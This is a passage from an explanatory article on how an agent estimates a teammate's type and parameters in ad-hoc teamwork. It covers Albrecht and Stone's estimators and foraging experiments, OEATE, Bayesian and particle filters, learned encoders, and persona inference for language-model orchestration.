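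where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In this formula, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount rate. The agent then takes the action with the highest value with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise, so ε is its exploration rate.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, γ is 0, and the table starts at zero. The partner goes left twice, earning 1 and then 0, and right once, earning 0.4. The table's value is now α(1 − α) for left and 0.4α for right. With α = 0.5 these are 0.25 and 0.20, so the partner prefers left, but with α = 0.8 they are 0.16 and 0.32, so it prefers right.

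Suppose ε = 0.1. If A changes its estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.8 but keeps the old table, it will still give left a probability of 0.95, although a partner with α = 0.8 would go left with probability 0.05. To predict correctly, A has to rebuild the table from the start of the interaction with the new α.

The exploration rate causes no such problem, because it matters only when the agent chooses an action. Albrecht and Stone call a parameter *Markovian* if its past values make no difference once its current value is known. In this example ε is Markovian, while α and γ are not.

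The foraging types have the same problem in a simpler form. Each one remembers the destination it is walking to, which it chose based on what it could see. If A now thinks the partner sees further than A had assumed, the partner may have been heading for a different item all along.

Rebuilding takes a lot of computation in long interactions. If A replays the full history after each of 150 steps, it has to run a single type through 11,325 steps in total instead of 150. Some types allow shortcuts, depending on how their parameters affect their memory, but A can't rely on having one if the type is a black box.

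### Why every action needs some probability

If A uses a single estimate for each parameter, it can permanently rule out the partner's true type, a risk that a full distribution over parameter values would avoid. Suppose the partner is a Q-learner with ε = 0.5, but A's current estimate is ε = 0. The partner explores and takes an action that isn't the best in its table. A's estimate gives that action zero probability, so A drops the Q-learner type, even if it would have found the correct ε a few steps later.

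Albrecht and Stone therefore require that an action with positive probability under some parameter values have it under all of them. For their foraging types, they ensure this by adding 0.01 to the probability of each of the five actions and rescaling. An action that the type would otherwise take with certainty then has a probability of 1.01/1.05, or 0.962, and each of the other four has a probability of 0.0095.

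With these numbers, a type can recover from a wrong estimate, but slowly. Each time the true type mispredicts a move that a rival type predicted, the odds shift against it by a factor of 101. If this happens twice before the estimate is corrected, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 against it. Correcting the estimate doesn't undo this, because step 5 scores each action only once, using the estimate A held at the time. The odds become even again only after the rival mispredicts two moves that the true type predicts correctly.

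### Which types to re-estimate

Updating every type after every action is the safest choice but the slowest. The 2017 paper compares it with two rules that each pick one type to update per step.

*Posterior selection* draws the type to re-estimate at random from the current belief, so a type with probability 0.6 has a 60% chance of being selected. A therefore re-estimates the types that seem likely more often, but this can keep an error from being corrected. If the true type starts with a bad estimate, its probability falls, so A rarely re-estimates it and the estimate stays bad. For example, if the true type's probability has fallen to 0.01 and stays there, A has a 37% chance of never selecting it in the next 100 steps.

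*Bandit selection* favours types whose parameter estimates are still changing. It treats the choice of which type to re-estimate as a multi-armed bandit problem, where the best of several options has to be found by trying them. The reward for re-estimating a type is the sum of the absolute changes in its parameter estimates, divided by the combined width of the parameters' intervals.

In the foraging task, skill can range from 0 to 1, and view radius and view angle from 0.1 to 1, so the combined width is 2.8. If an update moves the skill estimate by 0.1 and the radius estimate by 0.3 but doesn't change the angle estimate, the reward is 0.4/2.8, or about 0.14. Albrecht and Stone used the UCB1 algorithm, which adds a bonus for rarely tried types to each type's average reward so far and picks the type with the highest total. Four other bandit algorithms they tried, including ones designed for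 rewards that change over time, did no better.

Bandit selection rewards large changes in an estimate, on the assumption that estimates eventually converge and a large change is therefore probably a large step towards the right value. But an estimate that jumps around without improving also earns high rewards, and the true type's estimate may not change until the partner does something informative.

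### Climbing a fitted curve

Each of the three estimators starts from a function f(p), the probability of the partner's latest action under a type with parameter value p.

Suppose A is estimating the skill level of a partner that heads for the heaviest item it can lift alone, or for the heaviest of all if it can lift none. The partner sees items of level 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in different directions and steps towards the 0.6 item. Under this type, its skill must lie between 0.6 and 0.9, so f is 0.962 in that range and 0.0095 elsewhere.

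*Approximate gradient ascent* works as follows:

1. Run the type at a few parameter values. The experiments used five evenly spaced ones, here 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Fit a polynomial to the results. The experiments used degree 4.
3. Compute the slope of the polynomial at the current estimate.
4. Move the estimate uphill.

In this example, only the sample at 0.75 has a high probability. The fitted curve has its main peak near 0.83, which is inside the correct range. But to pass through all five points, it also has to form a small hump near 0.10 and dip below zero between 0.25 and 0.5. If A's current estimate is between about 0.10 and 0.38, the gradient points towards the hump and away from the correct range.

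Albrecht and Stone observed this kind of failure in their experiments. The functions often had several peaks, so the gradient pointed away from the true value. The functions could also change drastically from one step to the next. In addition, the method's only record of earlier actions is the current estimate, so the latest action dominates.

Gradient ascent on the probability itself has a more basic problem. Suppose a Q-learner has two actions and only ε is unknown. It takes the better-valued action with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2, so the slopes of these probabilities with respect to ε are −1/2 and +1/2. With a fixed step size, each better-valued action lowers the estimate of ε by as much as each worse-valued one raises it. For any true ε below 1, the partner takes the better-valued action more than half the time, so the estimate drifts to zero. Gradient ascent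 on the log probability would fix this, because rare actions would move the estimate further.

### Bayesian updating with polynomials

*Approximate Bayesian updating* keeps a belief over the parameter values of each type, in addition to the belief over the types. It stores this belief as a polynomial and updates it in five steps:

1. Fit a polynomial to f, as in gradient ascent.
2. Multiply it by the polynomial that represents the current belief. Two polynomials of degree 4 give one of degree 8.
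3. Sample the product at a few points and fit a new polynomial of degree 4 to them, so that the degree doesn't grow with every observation.
4. Divide by the area under the curve, so that the belief sums to one.
5. Extract an estimate from the belief. The experiments used the average of ten random draws, which was more robust than taking the maximum.

If A initially considers all skill levels equally likely, a single step towards the 0.6 item gives an average estimate of about 0.7. This update doesn't depend on the previous estimate, so A can't get stuck near 0.10 as it did with the gradient. A multiplies the likelihood of each later observation into the same belief, so the method retains information from earlier observations.

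A fitted polynomial can be negative between its sample points, which a probability can't be. Albrecht and Stone therefore count negative areas as positive in step 4. They also warn against using negative samples in step 3, because the errors could grow from one update to the next.

Five sample points are also very few. A polynomial of degree 4 passes exactly through five points, so the belief is just five numbers with a curve drawn through them. Suppose the items had levels 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7, and the partner went for the middle one. Its skill would have to lie between 0.55 and 0.7, but none of the five sample points does. The type would give the observed step a probability of 0.0095 at all five, so the fitted curve would be flat. A would then learn nothing about the partner's skill from a very informative move, a problem that gradient ascent shares.

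In the experiments, both methods also fitted a separate polynomial for each parameter. This takes only five sample points per parameter, whereas covering every combination of five values for three parameters would take 125. But A then can't represent dependencies between parameters, such as "either the radius is short or the angle is narrow". Albrecht and Stone suggest grouping strongly correlated parameters and fitting one joint polynomial per group.

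### Searching over the whole history

*Exact global optimisation* doesn't fit a polynomial at all. It looks for the parameter values that give the highest probability to everything the partner has done so far:

F(p) = π(a₀ | H₀, θ, p) · π(a₁ | H₁, θ, p) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ, p)

Computing F for one setting of the parameters requires running the type through the entire history, so the method uses Bayesian optimisation to limit the number of settings it tests. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the values of F computed so far. For every untested setting, the model gives a predicted value of F and the uncertainty of that prediction. The method then tests the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far, adds the result to the model and repeats. The main experiments stopped after ten settings.

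The word "exact" refers to the function being searched, and ten tests may not find its highest point. The estimates often jumped between very different values from one step to the next because each new search could end at a different point. But the method varies all parameters together, so it can find combinations that fit, and it isn't restricted to five fixed values per parameter.

It also produces F, the likelihood of the whole history under the new estimate, but the rest of the algorithm doesn't use this value. A could rebuild its belief over types from F whenever an estimate changes, which would remove the lasting penalty for early mistakes. The 2017 paper doesn't test this variant, which might favour types with more flexible parameters, since each type would be judged by its best fit.

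Recent work still scores hypotheses against a whole history. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) compares the observed trajectory with those that candidate partner capabilities produce in simulation.

### The foraging experiment

Albrecht and Stone tested all combinations of selection rules and estimators in level-based foraging. The small world was a 10 × 10 grid with two agents, five items and a limit of 100 time steps. The large one was a 15 × 15 grid with three agents, ten items and a limit of 150 steps, so A had to estimate two partners at once. They ran every combination on the same 500 random instances of each world.

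Each partner could be one of four types, two of them leaders and two followers. One leader type went to the furthest item it could see. The other went to the heaviest item below its own level, or the heaviest of all if there was none. Followers picked another agent and went to the item that agent would choose if it were a leader. One follower type picked the furthest visible agent, and the other picked the strongest agent above its own level, or the furthest if there was none. A knew the four rules but began each instance with equal belief in each and with random parameter values.

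A planned with tree search using sampled types, running 300 simulated continuations per step in the small world and 500 in the large one. An instance counted as completed if the team collected all items in time.

Two baselines show how much the parameters matter. The first had the correct parameter values for the true type and fixed random values for the other three types, while the second had fixed random values for all four. In the small world, the first completed 98% of instances and the second 71%. In the large world, the rates were 79% and 41%.

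When both baselines completed their instances, their average times differed by less than ten steps, because the tree search often chose similar actions despite the wrong parameters. The random baseline did worse because it never finished some instances. In those, its wrong predictions kept it in a cycle of useless actions, so extra time would have made little difference.

The gap of 27 to 38 percentage points is partly due to the test's design, so other tasks may not show one as large. Albrecht and Stone made the types choose the furthest item or agent because this penalises wrong estimates more. If a partner goes to the nearest item, overestimating its view makes no difference to the prediction.

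The table compares how well the three estimators helped A identify the true type, measured by A's average final belief in that type, and how long each took to update one type once. The belief figures are for the small world, with A updating all types at every step.

| Parameter values | Final belief in the true type | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the true type | 0.975 | – |
| Random, never updated | 0.314 | – |
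| Gradient ascent | 0.313 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.401 | 0.05 |
| Global optimisation, 10 settings | 0.482 | 1 |
| Global optimisation, 50 settings | 0.574 | – |

With 20 settings, global optimisation took 2.3 seconds per update, and the time rose slowly as the history grew. Both beliefs and completion rates improved from gradient ascent to Bayesian updating to global optimisation. In both worlds, the completion rate of global optimisation approached that of the baseline with correct parameters as the number of settings increased.

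The beliefs in the true type are low considering that A started with 0.25 for each type. By the end of an instance, A had usually put more than 90% of its belief on a single type, so an average of 0.482 suggests that A settled on the true type in only about half the instances and was confident in a wrong one in the rest.

The 0.975 probably overstates what perfect estimation could achieve. In that baseline, the true type had the correct parameter values, while the other three types had random ones and predicted badly. When A estimates parameters for every type, the wrong types also fit the partner's behaviour better.

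### One update per step was about as good as four

Re-estimating one type per step performed about as well as re-estimating all four and took roughly a quarter of the computing time. The saving is large with the slowest estimator. In the large world, A considers four types for each of two partners. At one second per update, updating all eight takes 8 seconds per step, or 20 minutes over 150 steps. Updating one type per partner takes 2 seconds per step, or 5 minutes over the same 150 steps.

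It is a little surprising that this works for Bayesian updating. If A skips a type after an action, that type's parameter estimate never takes the action into account, because each update uses only the latest action. With global optimisation, the action is still used later, since the next search covers the whole history. Skipping may work with Bayesian updating because many actions are redundant. Once a partner has chosen a distant item, its first steps towards the item may reveal the choice, and the remaining steps add little information.

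Bandit selection of which types to update significantly outperformed posterior selection in every combination except global optimisation in the small world, where the two were equivalent. Albrecht and Stone found that beliefs often concentrated on a few types early, so posterior selection kept updating those. The bandit's rewards were more even across types, which made it explore more.

### Why lower error didn't mean more completed tasks

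Bayesian updating estimated the true type's parameters with a substantially lower average error than global optimisation, but global optimisation completed more instances. Albrecht and Stone found that global optimisation more often had the right combination of parameter values, which A needed in many cases to plan the correct actions.

For example, suppose the partner always goes to the furthest item it can see, and it can see the furthest item on the floor only if its view radius and view angle are both above 0.4. If it goes to a closer item instead, A can conclude that the radius or the angle is below 0.4, but not which.

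If all values between 0.1 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, the remaining possibilities average about 0.43 for both the radius and the angle. But a partner with those two values would have seen the far item and gone there, so the averages together contradict the observation they came from.

Suppose the partner's true values are a radius of 0.2 and an angle of 0.9. The averages are off by 0.23 and 0.47. An estimate with the values swapped, a radius of 0.9 and an angle of 0.2, is off by 0.7 on both, but it correctly predicts that the partner will ignore the far item. The averages get this prediction wrong, even though their mean error is half as large. An estimator that searches for a well-fitting combination can return the swapped values or the true ones, but it is unlikely to return the averages.

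The way Bayesian updating produces its estimates may also make them look better than they are. Their mean error dropped substantially after the first time step and then barely changed. Some of that drop would occur even if A learned nothing. A random guess at a random value between 0.1 and 1 is off by 0.30 on average. The average of ten random draws from the same interval is usually close to the middle, so it is off by only about 0.23. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since Bayesian updating also led to better beliefs about the types than random values did. But an estimate near the middle of the range can have a small error and still be useless for predicting what the partner sees.

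The errors of global optimisation differed a lot between the parameters, and the search seemed to treat skill as less relevant than the view parameters. This is likely because two of the four types, the leader that goes to the furthest item and the follower that copies it, never use their own skill level when choosing a target. They also try to lift whatever they reach, whether or not they are strong enough, so their skill can't be identified from their actions.

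A failed lift, however, would put an upper limit on the partner's level. If A has level 0.4 and both robots pull at an item of level 0.7 without moving it, the partner's level must be below 0.3. The algorithm doesn't use such evidence, because it scores only the partner's actions. In their slides on the method, Albrecht and Stone note that A doesn't know what the parameters mean. This keeps the method general, but a designer who knows that a parameter is a lifting strength should add the results of lifts to the likelihood.

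### Choosing an estimator

Bayesian updating is the reasonable default when A has to act several times per second. Albrecht and Stone judge it the best tradeoff between completed tasks and computing time. Placing the sample points by hand is probably better than spacing them evenly. In foraging, the predicted behaviour changes where the partner's skill crosses an item's level, so there should be at least one sample between each pair of neighbouring levels. Parameters that can explain the same action, such as view radius and view angle, should share a joint polynomial if A has enough computing time.

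Global optimisation makes more sense when A has a second or more per decision and there are only a few parameters whose combination matters. Any spare time is probably better spent testing more settings for one type than updating every type. One type with 20 settings took 2.3 seconds, whereas four types with 10 settings each took about 4 seconds and brought little benefit over updating one. These timings come from a Matlab program on a dual-core machine, and Albrecht and Stone expected a more efficient implementation to be drastically faster, so a designer should measure them again.

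There is little reason to use gradient ascent in the tested form. Each update is 0.02 seconds faster than with Bayesian updating, but in the small world A identified the true type no better than it did with random parameters.

These methods don't guarantee accurate estimates in larger tasks. Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues (2022), in *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution*, tested the gradient and Bayesian methods on a 30 × 30 grid with seven unknown teammates, and neither showed any sign of converging to a low error over 200 steps. They left out global optimisation because it was significantly slower and, they write, didn't predict better. The claim about prediction seems to conflict with the 2017 results, where global optimisation had the best completion rates and the most accurate beliefs about types, though not the lowest parameter error.

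Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues also found that better knowledge of teammates' types didn't always improve the team's performance. A designer should therefore compare estimators by how well they predict the partner's next actions and how many tasks the team completes. With a real partner, these are usually the only measures available, because the true parameter values are unknown.

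## Other ways to estimate a partner

The 2017 estimators score a parameter value by the probability it gives to each single action, and they need a list of types written as programs. They suit robot A's partner, which moves one grid cell at a time and follows one of four known rules, but not a person pushing against a robot arm, a teammate whose rule nobody has written down, or a language model with private instructions. Methods for these cases differ in speed, in the data they need, and in whether the numbers they assign to a partner are probabilities. The last difference matters because a planner that averages over types uses the numbers as probabilities even when they aren't.

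### Scoring candidates when a partner finishes a task

Most of a foraging partner's steps towards an item add little information about the partner. Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues built an estimator, On-line Estimators for Ad-hoc Task Execution (OEATE), that ignores single steps and tests its hypotheses only when a partner completes a task.

For each partner and each type, A keeps a fixed number of candidates. A candidate consists of one full set of parameter values, the item that a partner with those values would now be heading for, a success score and a failure score. The method has five steps:

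1. **Initialise.** A draws the candidates at random and predicts a target item for each.
2. **Evaluate.** When the partner collects an item, A raises the success score of every candidate that predicted it and the failure score of every other one. It copies the successful parameter values into a "bag" and removes candidates whose share of successes is below a threshold.
3. **Generate.** A refills the gaps. It builds most of the new candidates by taking each parameter value from a randomly chosen entry in the bag, and draws the rest at random.
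4. **Estimate.** A adds up the success scores of each type's candidates and divides by the total over all types. The result serves as the type's probability.
5. **Update.** If another robot has taken a candidate's predicted item, A predicts a new target for that candidate.

The scores go up by the number of steps between the prediction and the completed task, because a prediction made long in advance is less likely to be right by luck.

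The paper's worked example has two types with five candidates each. A partner of type 1 goes to the closest small item if its first parameter is below 0.5, and to the furthest small item otherwise. A partner of type 2 always goes to the closest big item. The partner collects the closest small item after four steps. Two type-1 candidates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.5), predicted this, so each scores 4, and A removes the other eight. A then refills type 1 with one random candidate and two that recombine the remaining candidates' values, (0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6). Type 2 gets five new random candidates. The probabilities of types 1 and 2 are now 8/8 and 0/8.

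Because each candidate is a complete set of values, A can keep both "short radius, wide angle" and "long radius, narrow angle", which a separate polynomial for each parameter can't represent. Recombination sometimes produces a bad mixture of the two, but such a candidate soon fails and disappears.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues prove that, as the number of completed tasks grows, the probability of the true type approaches 1 and A ends up using the true parameter values. The proof assumes that A sees the whole floor and that each parameter has a finite number of possible values. It also assumes that the true combination of type and parameters is more likely than any other to predict the next task correctly, and that every wrong combination predicts correctly only a limited number of times, however long the interaction lasts.

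Their foraging experiments seem to violate the first condition, which they call very light. None of the six types they define uses its skill level to choose a target, so a candidate with the wrong skill level predicts targets as well as the true one. The theorem therefore can't explain any improvement in the skill estimate.

The limit on successes is also hard to meet. If new items keep appearing, the "furthest item" and the "item with the highest sum of coordinates" will occasionally be the same item, no matter how much time has passed. A wrong candidate that is right 60% of the time can stay above a threshold of 0.5 indefinitely and keep collecting points.

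The paper also bounds the number of draws needed to find the true combination of parameter values. With n parameters and ψ possible values for each, random search needs about ψⁿ draws. If a correct value for one parameter soon leads to a successful prediction, and wrong values enter each bag at most δ times, the paper's bound is of order n·ψ·(δ + 1)ⁿ. For n = 3, ψ = 100 and δ = 10, this is about 400,000 draws, a modest saving over the 1,000,000 for random search. But the bound is probably loose. A first finds a correct value for each parameter and then combines them, so it seems more accurate to add the draws for the two steps than to multiply them. That would give roughly 300 + 1,331 draws, ignoring constant factors.

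### How much better the estimates were

The main tests used the large grid with seven partners mentioned earlier, and A kept 100 candidates for each partner and type. A new item appeared whenever the team collected one. Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues ran each setting 20 times. With two possible types, OEATE's parameter error was significantly lower from the second step onwards than that of the 2017 gradient and Bayesian estimators. Its type error became significantly lower later, as the partners completed more tasks.

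OEATE's advantage in parameter error also held with four and six types, with a limited view of the floor, and in a second game where the team surrounds moving prey. Its advantage in type error was less consistent. With four types, OEATE beat both older estimators with 20 or 60 items on the grid, but not with 40 or 80. In the prey game, both older estimators identified types better than OEATE did.

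The number of completed tasks usually didn't differ significantly between the methods. The clearest exception was a team with 15 partners, where OEATE completed the most. OEATE had no significant advantage when the partners followed rules that weren't on A's list.

The size of the gains is hard to judge because the paper reports them as plots and p-values. All parameters lay between 0.5 and 1, so always guessing 0.75 would give an average error of 0.125, and guessing at random would give 0.167. In their short summary of the work, Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues plot the errors on an axis from 0.10 to 0.20. OEATE's estimate is a weighted average over many candidates, so part of its lead over a method that keeps one estimate may come from averaging, as with Bayesian updating in the 2017 experiments.

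The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The bag and the weighting by steps each made type estimates worse when used alone, but improved them when used together.

### Adding evidence instead of multiplying it

After the first completed task, OEATE's type probabilities are close to those from Bayes' rule. A drew the candidates at random, so the share of a type's candidates that predicted the task estimates the task's probability under that type, averaged over its parameters. If two of five candidates predicted the task under one type and all five did under another, the types' probabilities are 0.29 and 0.71. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if the priors are equal and partners never deviate from their targets.

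After that, the two methods differ because OEATE adds evidence instead of multiplying it as Bayes' rule does. Suppose one type predicts all of ten tasks and another predicts only the first eight, with equal scores for each task and the same number of candidates. OEATE assigns them 10/18 and 8/18, or 0.56 and 0.44. If each choice were between two items, and each type went to its predicted item with probability 0.9, Bayes' rule would give odds of 81 to 1, or 0.99 for the better type. OEATE's numbers measure past success, so a planner that treats them as probabilities will hedge against the worse type far more than the evidence justifies.

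One advantage of this over Bayes' rule is that a type with a score of zero can recover, because A keeps generating new candidates for it.

OEATE is a good choice if partners complete many separate tasks and A can see who completed each one. It is less useful if tasks take a long time, since A learns nothing from the partner's first steps towards an item. If A's view is limited, it still needs a signal when tasks are completed out of sight, and the researchers suggest putting radio transmitters on the boxes.

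### A closed-form update for what a partner wants

A *filter* keeps a probability distribution over unknown quantities and revises it after every observation, without storing the history. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) uses a filter for physical interaction, such as a person and a robot steering the same machine. In a *differential game*, a state x changes continuously in response to both agents' inputs. Each agent tries to minimise its own total penalty over time, which is made up of Q(x) for being in a bad state and R·u² for effort, where u is the agent's input.

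If each agent is already playing its best response to the other, the partner's behaviour satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

0 = Q(x) + R·u² + V′(x)·ẋ

V(x) is the partner's total future cost from state x, V′ is the slope of V, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The equation means that the cost the partner incurs at each moment equals the rate at which its total future cost falls.

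Bianchin and colleagues write Q and V as weighted sums of known functions, such as powers of x, which makes the equation linear in the unknown weights. Suppose x is the distance from a target, Q = q·x², V = v·x² and R = 1, and the partner's input adds directly to ẋ. The best input is then u = −v·x, and an observer has two linear equations:

2x·v = −2u

2x·ẋ·v + x²·q = −u²

If the observer measures x = 2, ẋ = −3 and u = −2, the first equation gives v = 1 and the second gives q = 2. This partner weights squared distance twice as heavily as squared effort. The observer has to fix R in advance, because multiplying both weights by the same constant doesn't change the partner's behaviour.

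Real measurements are noisy and real partners are not perfectly optimal, so the general relation includes an error term:

y = Φ·W + η

W contains the unknown weights, the observer computes y and Φ from measurements, and η is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. If the current belief about W is Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, the belief after the next sample is also Gaussian, and the observer can compute it directly:

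- predicted value: ŷ = Φ·m
- uncertainty of the prediction: S_y = Φ·S·Φᵀ + Σ
- gain: K = S·Φᵀ·S_y⁻¹
- new mean: m + K·(y − ŷ)
- new covariance: (I − K·Φ)·S·(I − K·Φ)ᵀ + K·Σ·Kᵀ

Suppose the observer in the example starts with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for v, and uses only the first equation, which becomes 4 = 4v plus noise of variance 4. The prediction is 2, its variance is 16 + 4 = 20, and the gain is 4/20 = 0.2. The new mean is 0.5 + 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 0.9, and the variance of v drops to 0.2.

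### How far to trust the Gaussian

Bianchin and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In a game with four state variables, an observer used 30 samples, or 0.3 seconds of data, to predict the other player's inputs, and the average prediction closely followed the true inputs. They then drew 10,000 sets of weights from the belief, simulated the resulting trajectories over six seconds, and put an envelope around them. With 99% confidence, at most 5.31% of further trajectories drawn from the same belief would leave the envelope. This guarantee covers the real partner only if the belief is right.

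After 500 updates (5 seconds) in a second test, with nonlinear dynamics, the estimated value functions closely matched the true ones in the region the agents had visited. The uncertainty stayed high elsewhere, as it should.

The belief is formally a proper probability distribution, but it may be overconfident for several reasons. One is that the update treats errors in successive samples as independent. If the cost functions are slightly wrong, samples taken 0.01 seconds apart will have nearly the same error. The update then counts a hundred samples per second as a hundred pieces of evidence when they may be worth only a few.

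With a fixed Σ, the update also never increases the uncertainty of the estimate. A surprising observation makes no difference, because y doesn't appear in the formula for the new covariance. Bianchin and colleagues, however, write that behaviour which conflicts with the estimate can show up as increased uncertainty. If a partner suddenly changes its goal, the mean will shift but the observer will stay as confident as before. To detect such a change, a designer could compare y − ŷ with S_y and flag errors that are repeatedly too large.

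Finally, a Gaussian includes negative values. In the four-variable game, each unknown cost weight has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the prior gives each weight a 16% chance of being negative, which would mean that the partner likes errors or effort.

This method is the obvious choice when the interaction is continuous, the observer knows the dynamics and can measure both agents' inputs, and decisions must be made many times per second. It doesn't suit agents that haven't adapted to each other, because it assumes that both already play their best responses.

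### Particles and a reliability gate

If the parameters don't enter linearly, an observer can use a *particle filter*. It draws many parameter settings, called particles, and multiplies each one's weight by the probability that setting gave to the observed action. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Mahadew and Shock's payoffs. Its agents maximise (1 − w) times their own payoff plus w times the other's, which corresponds to an altruism level of λ = w/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 is the same as λ = 1.

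Each particle has four numbers: a general bias b towards cooperating, a reciprocity k, a choice consistency β and a concern w. The opponent's chance of cooperating is

P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(b + k·f + 5w − p − 1)))

Here f is +1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and p is the opponent's estimate of how likely the agent is to cooperate. The term 5w − p − 1 is the advantage of cooperating, in payoff units, for an opponent with concern w.

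Early in a game, the particles disagree and their weighted average is unreliable. The agent therefore blends it with a default prediction, which treats the opponent as self-interested:

prediction = r · learned + (1 − r) · default

The reliability r is between 0 and 1 and rises as the particles' predictions agree more. If the particles predict cooperation with probability 0.9 and the default is 0.3, the blended probability is 0.45 at r = 0.25 and 0.84 at r = 0.9.

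The weights follow Bayes' rule, so the learned part behaves like a probability over the particles. The gate r does not behave like a probability, because it measures how much the particles agree rather than how accurate they are. If every particle makes the same mistake, r is still high. Weight also tends to concentrate on a few particles over time, and these will often agree whether or not they are right. A simple alternative is to treat the default as one more hypothesis. Starting from r = 0.5, an observed cooperation would raise r to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, because the learned model gave cooperation three times the probability that the default did. An observed defection would lower r to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.13.

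Behaviour also cannot determine the bias b and the concern for others w separately, because they appear only in the sum b + 5w. An opponent with b = 2.5 and w = 0 behaves exactly like one with b = 0 and w = 0.5, in every round and with any history. The estimate of w therefore depends partly on the initial spread of particles, however many rounds are played. Albarracin and colleagues report that the inferred bias became strongly positive against a concerned opponent (w = 0.7) and negative against a mostly selfish one (w = 0.1), as one would expect if part of the concern was counted as bias.

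Inferring the opponent's parameters had a modest effect on behaviour. Against an opponent with w = 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds for an agent with w = 0.4, and from 1.8% to 2.2% for an agent with w = 0.2. Two agents with w = 0 never cooperated with each other, with or without the filter. An agent with w = 0.6 cooperated in at least 97% of rounds even against an opponent that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing, because its concern for the other agent stayed fixed whatever it inferred.

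Particle filters also work poorly when there are many partners. Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues tested a filter in which each particle described all the partners at once. With seven partners and two types, they used 1,400 particles for 128 combinations of types, or about 11 particles per combination to cover every difference in skill and view. The errors showed no sign of converging to a low level. Using one filter per partner avoids the need to cover these combinations, as long as each partner's behaviour can be judged separately.

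### Learning a type vector from data

All the methods so far need somebody to write down how partners might behave. A neural network can instead learn this from recordings of many earlier partners. An *encoder* reads the history one step at a time and compresses it into a vector z, a short list of numbers that plays the role of the type. A second network predicts the partner's next action from z and the current state. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

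loss = −Σ log P(observed action | state, z)

over all the recordings. Nobody has to label the partners, because the actions themselves show whether z was useful.

According to Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues, Rabinowitz and colleagues took this approach in their "machine theory of mind" (2018), which learns from a population of agents and then characterises a new agent as it acts. Rahman and colleagues (2020) developed graph-based policy learning for open teams, whose members come and go. A graph neural network suits such teams because it applies the same computation to every member and every link between members, so the same network still works when the team changes size.

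The loss is lowest when the network predicts each action with its true frequency among training partners with the same history. Bayes' rule gives the same prediction if the prior is the mix of partners in the training data. The numbers in z, however, are not probabilities, and a value of 0.8 in the third position has no predefined meaning.

At the fork from the first example, suppose half the training partners go left with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.3. After one left move, an ideal network predicts another with probability 0.66, as would a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 for each type. If 90% of the training partners were of the first type, it would predict 0.78. The choice of training partners therefore sets the prior, even if nobody intended it. For a partner unlike any in the recordings, the training data do not constrain the prediction, and the network may be confidently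 wrong.

The main drawback is the amount of data such networks need, which Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues put at thousands or even millions of observations. They also note that the graph-based results were limited to a 10 × 10 grid with five agents, and that the network received the agents' skill levels as input instead of inferring them. They also discuss Hayashi and colleagues (2020), who combined the two approaches by using a recurrent network trained on past experience to supply a particle filter with new particles. This method still needed thousands of experiences and a list of types.

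An encoder makes sense when a designer has a simulator or large logs and expects new partners to resemble the old ones. A short list of written types is probably better when there are only a few interactions with an unusual partner.

### Estimates that carry over to a new task

If A learns during foraging that its partner can lift 0.3 and sees only a narrow cone, both facts still matter when the same partner starts loading a lorry, whereas a type vector learned in foraging or a rule like "go to the furthest item" is of little use there. The 2026 method of Tisnikar and colleagues aims at this kind of transfer. It compares a partner's observed path with simulated paths for different capabilities.

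Estimates of a partner's capabilities transfer to a new task only if that task depends on the same capabilities and the old task revealed them. For example, watching a partner carry only light items gives a lower limit on its strength but no upper limit. The distance between the partner's observed and simulated paths is also not a probability, so before A can use it in Bayes' rule, a designer has to specify how likely a partner with given capabilities is to stray from its simulated path by each distance.

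### A posterior over written personas

Language models make it possible to write a type in ordinary language. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a central program that assigns work to several agents, each with a *persona*, a goal or preference that it doesn't reveal. In one example, a ride-hailing driver may avoid long trips, stay in a familiar zone or work only when prices are high, and the platform sees only which orders the driver accepts.

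Earlier systems kept the belief about a partner as text. Shi and colleagues describe Hypothetical Minds, by Cross and colleagues (2025), which keeps a hypothesis about each partner in ordinary language and rewrites it when it fails. Text can express ideas that no fixed list contains. But a sentence such as "this driver probably dislikes long trips" doesn't specify how likely that is, and no rule determines how much one accepted long trip should change it. According to Shi and colleagues, early errors in such text tend to persist because only the description carries over from one turn to the next.

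Their own method, HARP, takes the belief out of the text. It uses a fixed library of personas and keeps one probability per persona for each agent. It then repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Draw one persona for each agent from the current probabilities.
2. Plan the assignments as if the drawn personas were correct.
3. Observe what each agent does.
4. Update each agent's persona probabilities by Bayes' rule.

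The designer calibrates the likelihood of each action under each persona beforehand, so the update itself needs no calls to a language model.

### When separate beliefs are enough

Keeping one belief per agent takes much less storage than keeping a table of all combinations of personas. With four personas, three agents need 12 numbers instead of 64, and 20 agents need 80 instead of about a trillion.

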